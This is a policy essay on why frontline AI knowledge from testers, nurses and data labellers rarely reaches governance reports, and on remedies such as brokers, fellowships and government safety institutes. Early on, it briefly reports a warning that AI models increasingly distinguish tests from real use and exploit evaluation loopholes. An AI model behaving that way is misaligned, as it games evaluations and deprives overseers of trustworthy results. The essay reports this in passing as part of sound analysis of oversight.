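# Collaboration between practitioners, academics and policymakers in AI safety and governance: the barriers and what has worked

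## Who knows what about AI, and how knowledge reaches policy

AI governance uses laws, standards, codes and company rules to control how people may build, sell and use artificial intelligence. AI safety is the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Both draw on practitioners, who know AI from working with it; academics, who study it; and policymakers, who write the rules or advise those who do. A recurring barrier to collaboration is that what people learn from testing AI systems, using them and fixing the problems they cause seldom reaches the documents that guide the rules.

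### The three groups

A practitioner is someone whose knowledge of AI comes from working with it rather than studying or regulating it. The term includes both the head of an AI company and a hospital clerk. Frontline practitioners are the narrower group who deal directly with AI systems or their effects, and they do at least three distinct kinds of work.

People who build and test models at AI companies know which tests a model passed and how far to trust the results. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned survey of research, warned that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). People who run such tests every day probably see this behaviour well before a survey reports it.

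Others work outside AI but use it in their jobs, such as nurses, teachers and welfare caseworkers. *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reports that the share of nurses who use AI daily has doubled to 32%. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Wells and Park (2026) used focus groups with nurses to help build an inventory of the tools they encounter. To illustrate, they describe a composite nurse who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one twelve-hour shift, from scheduling software to a screen that explains discharge instructions, though this doesn't show how common such shifts are. They also found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools and give them no guidance on who is responsible for errors.

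A third kind of frontline practitioner labels the data that models learn from, or moderates content that people or models produce. These workers know where written instructions fail, such as when an image fits no category or when only a local speaker would recognise an insult. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 meeting on AI governance counted data annotation among the stages at which safety has to be built in. Participants who work with victims of online harm complained that the forums where AI safety is debated lack frontline actors. This evidence comes from only one meeting, though the people who gave it were in a good position to know.

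The research institute Data & Society gives a general reason for wanting all three kinds of knowledge: a technology's safety in use depends on bureaucracy, human labour, social convention and power as well as its design. A developer's own tests can show little about those other factors.

Academics here include university researchers and, more loosely, the staff of research institutes and think tanks. Policymakers include elected politicians and the officials who work under them. The groups overlap, and people move between them. A scientist at an AI company who publishes papers is a practitioner who works partly like an academic, and a nurse who moves into hospital informatics gradually stops being a frontline practitioner.

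### How a governance report or rule comes about

A governance report is a document meant to inform or guide rules for AI, such as an expert assessment, a framework, a standard or a code of practice. Someone sets its agenda, calls for evidence, drafts it and sends the draft to reviewers, and then an authority decides whether to adopt it. The *International AI Safety Report* and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both went through these steps. The Code sets out how makers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

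Politicians and officials set the agenda in both cases. Leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for an evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and the UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. After consultation, Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered. The AI Act made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for the EU code. Frontline practitioners have hardly any say in the agenda unless a union, a journalist or a politician takes up their concern. Yet the agenda determines which problems are examined. A report on general-purpose AI excludes software that does one job in one hospital, even if that software works badly.

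Calls for evidence are more open. In *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) describe formal requests for evidence as one of the oldest ways governments draw on outside expertise. They counted 174 such activities, most of them probably British given how they searched, and found evaluations of only two. According to the European Commission, the AI Office opened its call for participants on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000, many of them professional organisations, took part in the opening session two months later. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, synthesises existing research, so what a tester or a nurse has noticed can be included only after somebody, usually an academic, has written it up.

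Drafting involves far fewer people. Bengio and colleagues list a writing team of just over 30, nearly all from universities, research institutes and think tanks. One writer came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, but none listed an AI developer, a hospital or a data-labelling firm as their affiliation. For the EU code, the drafters were independent experts whom the AI Office had appointed to chair four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

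Outsiders can take part again at the review stage, organisations more than individuals. Subject experts read early drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*. A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The civil society list has about 30 names but includes no trade union or association of nurses, data labellers or content moderators. Reviewers could not require changes, since the writers took up feedback "where appropriate". According to the European Commission, members of the EU working groups could speak in meetings, question the chairs and answer polls, and model providers had separate workshops.

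Whoever has authority over a matter decides what to adopt. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, so its effect depends on what governments do with it. Each company can choose whether to sign the EU code.

### Knowledge that people find hard to tell

These steps depend on written words, and some of what frontline practitioners know is hard to write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who gave the standard account of such tacit knowledge, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." For example, a cyclist knows how to keep a bicycle upright but may have no idea, or the wrong idea, of why it stays up.

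Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A person attends to a whole, such as a face or a cricket stroke, while relying on the many small particulars that make it up. Shifting attention to the particulars spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. Diagnosis works the same way. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside.

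Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could be partly recovered. Motion studies, for instance, can identify some of the movements in a skill after the fact, although a learner must still discover how to combine them. This suggests that watching people work, or working beside them, will recover more than a questionnaire can. It is also easy to label too much of what practitioners know as tacit, when often they could explain a fault but nobody has asked them to. Both problems appear in nursing. In Hagland's (2026) interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise said that nurses "aren't always good at explaining what they're actually doing", and also worried that developers build clinical tools without asking nurses at all.

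### Two communities, or a spectrum

Research on how knowledge reaches government began by studying academics and policymakers, and mostly left practitioners out. Its best-known idea is Nathan Caplan's two-communities theory of 1979. Caplan held that policymakers focus on immediate, practical problems while social scientists care about pure science and esoteric questions, and that this cultural difference is the main reason governments use so little research. Later writers added differences in language, incentives and pace. Surveys gave the theory some support. In one, 833 Canadian officials rated how often they adopted research on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the average was 2.15.

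The usual objection to treating academics and policymakers as two communities is that neither group is uniform. For *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, Newman, Cherney and Head (2015) surveyed 2,084 Australian public servants and interviewed 126. About 61% of those surveyed had written at least one document that drew on academic research in the previous year, and 58% searched academic databases. Others hardly used research. Newman and colleagues concluded that officials' contact with academia varies by degree, and that politicians, who face elections and party conflict, should be considered separately from administrators, who face a hierarchy and hope for promotion.

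The sample was not random. Managers often passed the survey on to staff, and people who like research may have been more likely to answer. The result also depends on the question asked, since Newman and colleagues describe research users as a minority of their respondents despite the 61% figure. Still, the finding that officials differ widely seems safe. If contact varies from person to person, the right official may be reachable even when the department as a whole is not.

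### What it means to use knowledge

Whether knowledge has reached policy depends on what counts as use. Carol Weiss, who studied the US government for years, distinguished seven meanings of research use in a 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Three kinds of use cover most cases.

Instrumental use means basing a decision on a research finding. Weiss thought it rare because it requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, a question that information can settle, and clear findings that arrive in time and don't conflict with strong political interests.

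Conceptual use is slower. Ideas from research spread and change how people see a problem, often without anyone remembering the source. Weiss believed that most social research had its influence this way and, according to Conaway, had already written in 1977 that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find the solution. Because nothing filters the ideas, wrong or sensational ones can spread just as well as sound ones.

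Tactical use means using research to defend a position already taken, or pointing to a study under way to deflect criticism. Weiss treated the use of research as political ammunition separately, but in both cases the decision comes before the evidence. So whether a governance report cites a piece of work is weak evidence of whether that work changed anything.

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) drew on studies of water management, farming research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries to propose three tests of whether knowledge is usable. Its user must find it relevant to a choice they face ("salient"), technically sound ("credible"), and produced by a process that is fair and respectful of different interests ("legitimate"). Because users make these judgements, the same document can pass with one audience and fail with another.

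Cash and colleagues argue that knowledge has to pass every test at once. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, answered questions that were of little interest to the governments it was written for, and they largely ignored it. Trying to pass one test can also make another harder to pass. Bringing officials into a study helps researchers choose relevant questions, but may make the science look political.

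One objection is that these are a scientist's criteria. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, a study based on more than seventy interviews with urban water policymakers, proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. The two lists differ less than they seem to, since Cash and colleagues already count timing and fit to the decision as part of relevance. Legitimacy has no obvious counterpart on the policymakers' list, and it is the criterion that people not involved in the decision are most likely to insist on.

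### An invented example: the nurse and the alert

In this invented example, a hospital installs software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software looks for gradual changes that busy staff can miss, such as a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours. A triage nurse in the emergency department learns that the software often gives false alarms for asthma patients who have just inhaled a drug to open their airways, because the drug speeds up the heart. The nurse also learns that it stays silent for some very ill patients. The nurse can see that they are ill but cannot quite say how.

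The nurse could describe the asthma problem in one sentence, but may never do so. Dismissing the alert takes one click, the software records the click without a reason, and nobody has said whose job it is to report a fault. Channels for reporting it do exist. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). But the nurse is more likely to tell the hospital's informatics team, who adjust a setting, which helps this hospital but not the software's other customers.

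Suppose a government body now plans guidance on AI. If it focuses on general-purpose models, the guidance won't cover the sepsis software. If it includes hospital software, its call for evidence reaches hospital managers, vendors and professors. A professor who studies the alert may report that staff dismiss 40% of warnings. The figure is credible but doesn't explain why staff dismiss them. A drafter could take it as a sign of careless nurses and propose that staff justify every dismissal in writing. At review, the vendor sends detailed comments, but the nurse is on shift and sends none. The body adopts the text, and the nurse has to write more justifications while still getting the same false alarms.

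The nurse's knowledge of the silent cases is even less likely to reach policy. A drafter could use it only if an observer in the department compared the nurse's judgement with what later happened to the patients.

Some of this filtering is reasonable, because a drafter who hears only the triage nurse could also write a bad rule. The nurse sees one department, remembers false alarms better than successes, and may not hear about a patient whom the alert flagged and a ward treated the next day. An informatics specialist knows how the alert moves through the record system and can check many more cases. Goettl told Hagland that redesigning an emergency department takes both kinds of nurse.

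There are three competing explanations for why knowledge like this often fails to reach policymakers. One is that the groups have too little contact, and governments too few experts, for anyone to find and understand it. Another is that secrecy and fear of legal trouble keep it inside companies, even when the people who hold it would like to talk. The third is that whose knowledge counts depends on who has power, so well-placed companies shape the rules. In extreme cases this leads to regulatory capture, where rules serve the industry instead of the public.

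## The view that the groups lack contact and governments lack experts

The simplest explanation is that the triage nurse and the official who drafts guidance on AI have never met, not that anyone is hiding what they know or shutting others out. They work to different deadlines, their employers reward them for different things, and each would have to explain much of their vocabulary to the other. The problem is worse in governments that employ few people with a technical background, because an official who doesn't know how companies test a model won't know which tester to contact.

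If the problem is that the groups lack contact and governments lack experts, the obvious remedies are to introduce people to each other, pay someone to translate between them, or hire experts. Researchers in other policy fields have tested closer contact in randomized trials. But most of the direct evidence for this explanation comes from people describing what gets in their way, and they may be wrong about that or prefer an answer that blames nobody.

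### What legislators say gets in the way

*Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* (Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert, 2023) is based on interviews with 24 people in and around the California legislature: three legislators, twelve staff from their offices, six research staff and three outside experts. The interviews were about health policy, but little in the answers is specific to health.

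Interviewees complained about time pressure. One described hearings that cover 25 to 30 bills, and another described the budget revision in May, when thousands of pages arrive and the legislature has until the end of the month to pass a budget. Academics tend to answer questions more slowly than lobbyists, so a staffer with a deadline asks a lobbyist.

Expertise was also scarce. One member of the research staff, who had a social science degree and no scientific background, said that staff don't use research they can't digest, and that lobbyists are very helpful for this reason. Term limits and low salaries also push people out before they have learnt where to look. Contact was missing even where both sides would probably have welcomed it. One interviewee regularly used a labour research group at the University of California and assumed that the university had other relevant groups, but said,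 "I don't have a mechanism to find them."

The study is small, covers one state, and relies almost entirely on interviews from 2019. People also told Ashtari and colleagues about two practices that don't fit the explanation, because more contact with academics wouldn't change them. Committee chairs choose the expert witnesses, and Republican interviewees said that Democrats cancelled hearings when offered witnesses with a competing view. Party leaders also press members to vote a certain way regardless of the research.

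AI probably makes the time problem worse. In September 2026 the editor Justin Hendrix told a Washington panel that members of Congress seemed to be putting out AI bills rapidly, some in response to headlines (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*). This was one observer's impression, but a legislator who drafts a bill within days of a headline has little chance to commission research or visit a hospital.

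### What universities reward

University researchers and the practitioners they want to work with are on different timelines. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 researchers, most of them academics, who build AI for charities, hospitals and public agencies. It covers 38 projects, including five of the team's own. An earlier study it cites found that 72% of such projects never leave research and development.

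Publishing was a large part of the trouble. A doctoral student in machine learning who works with a charity can spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper, while colleagues may publish three papers a year. Reviewers want new methods. One researcher described "smuggling" fieldwork into a methods paper as its application, and adding technical improvements that weren't much use to anyone. One of the paper's own authors had put trivial theorems into papers to satisfy reviewers.

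The partner organisations also had reasons to hold back. Their staff had other work to do and weren't paid for the extra work. Some had worked with researchers before, and one researcher said that partners feel "you just come and get a paper, and then you're gone." Even willing partners struggled to start a conversation because they didn't know what AI could do or what to ask for, and the researchers knew too little about the partners' work to suggest anything. In one project it took about half a year to discover that the partner had never collected the data the researchers needed.

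These researchers were trying to get a tool into use, which differs from getting a nurse's knowledge into a rule, but a university that gives no credit for a working system is unlikely to give much for comments on a draft code of practice. The sample leans towards academics in rich countries who have published in the field. Majumdar and colleagues also didn't interview the partners for this study, so they report the partners' motives second-hand.

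One of their stories is evidence against the idea that what's missing is contact. A senior official liked a proposal to use AI in wildlife conservation. When the researchers met the rangers, the rangers opposed the AI completely and said they needed better shoes and better guns. The two groups had met and understood each other, but the rangers wanted something else. The story also shows how easily a research team can mistake contact with an organisation's leaders for contact with the people who do the work.

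### Different words, different stages

Any differences in what academics and practitioners focus on should appear in their documents. *Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 empirical academic studies of how organisations govern AI with 27 practice documents from bodies such as standard-setters, consultancies, AI companies and think tanks, all dating from January 2022 to March 2025. The academic studies came mainly from leading information-systems journals and two conferences. For the practice documents, the team asked experts which organisations to search, found 292 documents, and excluded those that were mainly marketing, purely technical or purely legal, or that did not explain their method.

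They found three differences in emphasis between academic studies and practice documents. Academic studies tended to start from principles such as privacy or accountability, while practice documents went straight to policies, such as those on security and audit, often without stating the principle behind them. Academic studies described methods, such as a technique for detecting bias, and practice documents described organisational arrangements, such as who may access a model and what records to keep. Academic studies focused on the period before a system goes into use, when developers prepare data and approve the model, while practice documents paid more attention to monitoring, maintenance and incidents afterwards.

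The difference in timing matters most for frontline knowledge. The nurse's false alarms appear only after the hospital has switched the software on, the stage that the academic studies neglect. But Khan and colleagues don't report how many documents fall on each side, and a single author did the coding. Their "practice" documents also come from organisations such as KPMG, Google and UNESCO. A consultancy's guide to monitoring may be closer to hospital life than a journal article is, but nurses may have had no part in writing it.

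Zhong, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Global AI Governance*, argue that lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists struggle to work together on AI because of their disciplines' specialised terms and methods. Their data come from a panel of three experts, so this is closer to informed opinion than to a finding.

### The split between safety and ethics research

The researchers best placed to advise governments on AI's harms are divided between "safety" and "ethics". In this dispute, "safety" means only research on keeping very capable models under control and preventing their misuse. "Ethics" research is about harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for, mostly in systems already in use. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to human extinction draws money and talent away from helping people AI is harming now. Some on the engineering side complain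 that a demand for "justice" is too vague to build into a model.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 by searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then having a language model check the matches. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and counted the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They classified authors in the same way, based on their papers, and built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

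In that network, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined two people from the same camp, significantly more than when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random or rewired the ties. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

The split is real, but the headline figure overstates how sharp it is. Just over half of the 4,564 regular authors (2,328) were mixed, meaning they had published work that matched keywords from both camps' lists. The published percentages for safety authors (73.5%), ethics authors (68.2%) and everyone together (83.1%) fit exactly if the calculation allows for only two camps, so it seems to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. A single keyword from the other camp's list was enough to make an author mixed, so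 many of them may still belong firmly to one camp.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1% of authors account for 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. But with shuffled labels the figure was 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from AI research having a few extremely well-connected authors, whatever they work on. The same explanation applies to the network's fragility, because removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero in both the real and the shuffled networks.

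For practitioners, what the camps study may matter more than who writes with whom. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026, with Serena Oduro of Data & Society) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics at 6.0%. Only 1.1% of safety papers studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in use, compared with 10.5% and 4.8% of ethics papers. Researchers in safety, the faster-growing camp, are therefore less likely to have met people such as nurses or data labellers through their research. The wording also differed, with safety abstracts describing what a model does ("attacks", "jailbreak") and ethics abstracts describing who is affected.

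Different definitions explain some of this contrast. Silva defined safety narrowly, so most work on social bias was classed as ethics and most work on the reliability of ordinary systems went into a separate category. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety included much of that reliability work. Abstracts may also omit a study's participants. These differences can't fully explain the gap between 1.1% and 10.5%, but they make its exact size mean little. Silva attributes the split to safety research counting only some people's harms as catastrophic, which is an argument about power rather than lack of contact.

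Roytburg and Miller say that the split extends to policy, and complain that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias. This is overstated for the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which they cite, because it covered bias. The complaint fits the 2026 edition better, since it dropped the subject. They propose shared benchmarks that test a model for both security and fairness, joint conference sessions with reviewers from both camps, and studies that combine the two sets of methods.

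### Rules that need tools nobody has

A government's lack of expertise should be visible in its rules. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this by comparing AI rules and policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what engineers could do at the time.

They found several requirements that existing methods could not yet support. The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission if it uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, but outsiders could not verify whether anyone was training such a model. The Act also calls for developers to address possible bias in their training data, although researchers had no agreed definition of fairness. Several governments wanted companies to evaluate their models for dangerous abilities, but no evaluations existed for many of the risks.

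Reuel and colleagues conclude that governments need more technical staff and closer ties with AI researchers. But lawmakers sometimes set a requirement that nobody can yet meet because they want industry to find a way, as they have done with car emissions. A rule that requires a tool that doesn't exist is therefore evidence of ignorance only if its drafters didn't know the tool was missing. The comparison is also two years old, and the US executive order it examined is no longer in force.

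The complaint that government lacks experts crosses party lines. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues that a small team of analysts could have predicted trends such as AI's growing demand for energy, but that the federal government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity. A Federal News Network commentary from the other political side, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), calls for the government to rebuild its expertise now.

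### How briefings, brokers, secondments and fellowships are meant to work

The easiest remedy is a briefing, in which someone who knows a subject asks a legislator for half an hour to explain it. In May 2025, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, published an account by Leticia García Martínez of briefing more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies. García Martínez reported that very few of them were up to date on the risks of AI. This supports the idea that many politicians haven't heard the arguments because nobody has presented them. But a campaign group uses briefings to present its own views. Legislators can learn what ControlAI thinks about superintelligence this way, but they have no obvious way to learn what a content moderator knows.

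A briefing also loses its effect when the person who heard it leaves. For this reason, and because individuals can pick the evidence that suits them, the people Ashtari and colleagues interviewed thought a permanent knowledge broker would achieve more than training researchers to communicate or legislators to read research. A knowledge broker is a person or body whose job is to find out what one group needs and connect that group with people who have the relevant knowledge.

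Their favourite example was the California Health Benefits Review Program, a university-affiliated agency that summarises the evidence on every health insurance mandate proposed in the state. It works by removing reasons for distrust. Its funding doesn't depend on the legislature or the governor, its staff may not disclose their political beliefs at work, outside experts review its analyses, and it makes no recommendations. Legislators from both parties accept its estimates even when they disagree about the policy. The *International AI Safety Report* also makes no recommendations, but legislators can't use it to request a summary of the evidence on an upcoming bill.

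Brokers may also be individuals. One of the researchers in Majumdar and colleagues' study worked on HIV prevention through a team of social workers who already knew the drop-in centres for young people. The team recruited participants there and ran the intervention itself. *Why AI Built to Help Gets Shelved*, Majumdar's summary of the study, lists such brokers among the few things that sped projects up, along with giving the partner something useful in the first weeks. The drawback is that a newcomer who doesn't know the broker can't get in, which gives the broker some control over whose knowledge gets through.

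A secondment sends a person to work at another organisation for a time, after which they are expected to return to their old job. It is the remedy best suited to tacit knowledge. An official who spent three months beside the triage nurse could see which alerts the nurse ignores and ask why on the spot. A nurse on loan to a ministry could read a draft and notice that it would add paperwork without reducing false alarms. One researcher in the study of socially useful AI gained access to a partner's data only after sending a student to work there as an intern. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, offers outside experts something similar. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary hiring. The obvious risk is that people on loan keep their employer's interests in mind because they expect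 to go back.

Fellowships place experts in government for a fixed period, and the fellows usually have no job to return to afterwards. California's science fellowship programme placed doctoral students in legislative offices, where they could find and read studies that other staff couldn't. Interviewees valued the fellows highly but said the programme had shrunk. In Washington, TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with expertise in AI and biosecurity in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows are meant to answer an office's technical questions during the placement and, if they stay in policy, to serve as contacts for both engineers and officials.

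These remedies mostly move people with advanced degrees. A doctorate in machine learning qualifies someone for a fellowship, but ten years of labelling images does not, so a programme can meet its own goals without changing anything for frontline practitioners.

### The dispute over who pays the fellows

Congressional offices pay little or nothing for fellows because outside funders support them. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon wrote in *Politico* that Horizon fellows were working in offices that were shaping AI law, and that Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long prioritised catastrophic risk from AI. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would steer Congress away from present harms such as bias and towards speculative dangers and licensing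 rules that would suit the largest AI companies.

Horizon replied that its funders have no say in whom it selects or where fellows go, and that it takes no positions on policy. Fellows answer to their host office once they are placed. Supporters can also say that the practice is old and the donors are varied. Later in 2023, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If funding fellows gives donors influence, these companies gain it as well as the donors who worry about catastrophe.

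The reply deals well with the charge that donors instruct fellows, but less well with selection. A programme that describes AI risk as urgent will attract applicants who already think so and need no instruction. However, knowing a lot about advanced AI may itself make people more worried about it, in which case a cohort of worried fellows is not evidence of donor influence. A better test than either side's assurances would be to compare the AI bills and hearings of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that applied for one but did not get one.

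The California interviews suggest why the dispute will continue even if the fellows are scrupulous. Legislators discounted research staff who said they were non-partisan but answered to party leaders, and trusted bodies whose funding had no ties to those leaders. Public funding for fellowships would answer the objection, but legislatures cut public programmes when money is short.

### Government institutes that hire their own experts

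The most expensive remedy is for a government to employ the experts itself. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The British and American institutes have dropped "safety" from their names.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It describes itself as a startup inside government, with substantial funding and computing power and priority access to leading models. It recruits partly through pay, and its 2025 job adverts offered research staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, about half of it an allowance for technical skills on top of a civil service salary. Most British officials earn far less than this, though leading AI companies still pay far more.

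In March 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer that the AI Security Institute's tests had found a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An official with no technical training couldn't have found them or discussed them with the developers. The institute's experts also have access to the top of government. In September, the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the institute's newly appointed vice-chair, would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). In November, the institute's directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

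Parliament has had a harder time reaching them. In July 2026, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. The committee waited almost two months for a reply, and the date offered fell in a recess, when its members would be away. One scheduling failure doesn't establish a pattern, but it shows that expertise in one part of the state isn't automatically available to the rest.

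The institute's position has also become less settled, because Burnham's government decided in 2026 to disband the institute's parent department. Computer Weekly quotes the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko, who warned that a new department would take twelve months to get going, which he equated to three generations of frontier models.

CAISI, the American counterpart, has less money and more political trouble. It replaced the US AI Safety Institute, which had brought companies, universities and nonprofits together in a consortium. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the change and called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at only $15 million, too little for the tasks the administration has given it. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that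 Representative Jay Obernolte, who has proposed a law to make the centre permanent, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. FedScoop also reported that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January 2026 that it "can certainly benefit from more resources".

Pay also limits CAISI's hiring. The ceiling on most federal salaries was $195,200 in 2025, and a senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn several times that. Information about turnover at both bodies mostly concerns their leaders, and at CAISI it is not encouraging. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months in the job, and the head of its parent agency stepped in as acting director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that putting the centre into law would protect it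 from a hostile administration, and that the stability might help it attract talent. A scientist considering leaving a well-paid job would reasonably want to know that the new one will still exist in two years.

Hiring experts does not guarantee that anyone else will hear from them. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its test results on advanced models. However, the website of NIST, its parent agency, lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released ten days before the letter. If the reports were right, the centre had both the contact and the expertise that are missing according to this explanation, but its results were still withheld because a superior did not want them published.

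### Which experts governments should hire

People also disagree about what kind of expert is missing. In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue that technical tests alone aren't enough, because much depends on the institution that uses a system. They want governments to bring people from the social sciences and humanities into AI work, and to use those fields' methods when buying AI systems as well as when hiring.

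Staff numbers give their case some support. The UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which grew out of the government's centre for data ethics, had about 32.9 full-time staff in early 2024, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). The AI Security Institute has more than three times that many technical staff. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and neither figure shows how many social scientists each body employs.

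Silva's figures add a reason for concern about recruitment, because about one safety research paper in a hundred studies people. An institute that hires mainly from this field may get staff who go on testing models the way they learnt to. But Oduro worked on both Silva's paper and the 2024 brief, so the two don't count as independent support.

The case for hiring engineers first is that a government without them has to rely on developers' claims about what their models can do, whereas it can commission a social scientist from any university. Reuel and colleagues want more technical staff but reject the idea that technology alone can fix AI's harms. Few people on either side think one kind of expert is enough, so in practice they disagree about whom to hire next.

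Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out in the Commons that the AI Security Institute's testing before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. She asked whether Britain should stop relying on voluntary testing. A social scientist might say the case shows that the institute was looking for the wrong dangers. Dodds's point is stronger, because even a team with every kind of expertise would need the power to stop a release.

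The institute does social science as well as computer science, and has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people. A different kind of social scientist could spend a month in an emergency department and find out why staff dismiss the sepsis alert. But neither the British nor the American institute is likely to send one, since both concentrate on the most advanced AI models.

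## The view that secrecy and legal risk keep knowledge inside companies

Briefings and fellowships only work if participants are free to say what they know. A model tester at an AI company may not be, because the tester has signed a confidentiality agreement and the employer owns the test results. An official who meets the tester will then hear only what the company has cleared for release. On this view, the people who know most about AI systems are forbidden or afraid to speak, and more contact won't help until the law or the contracts change.

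The view is plausible because much of this knowledge exists in only one place. What a model does in training happens on one company's computers, whereas thousands of nurses can see a hospital alert go wrong. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) observed in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* that AI developers can best see what their models can do and how they behave. If those companies don't share what they know, nobody else can make up for it by working harder.

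### What employees risk by speaking

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (a stake in the company he had already earned) because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The company backed down after press coverage.

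That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower law gave them little protection because it ordinarily covers reports of illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared didn't involve breaking the law.

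In these contracts, a non-disparagement term bans criticism, even when every fact behind it is public, while a confidentiality term bans the disclosure of facts, even flattering ones. Trade secret law also applies, whatever the employee signed. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, which can include training methods and unpublished test results. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so the exception doesn't cover a tester who thinks a model is dangerous but legal.

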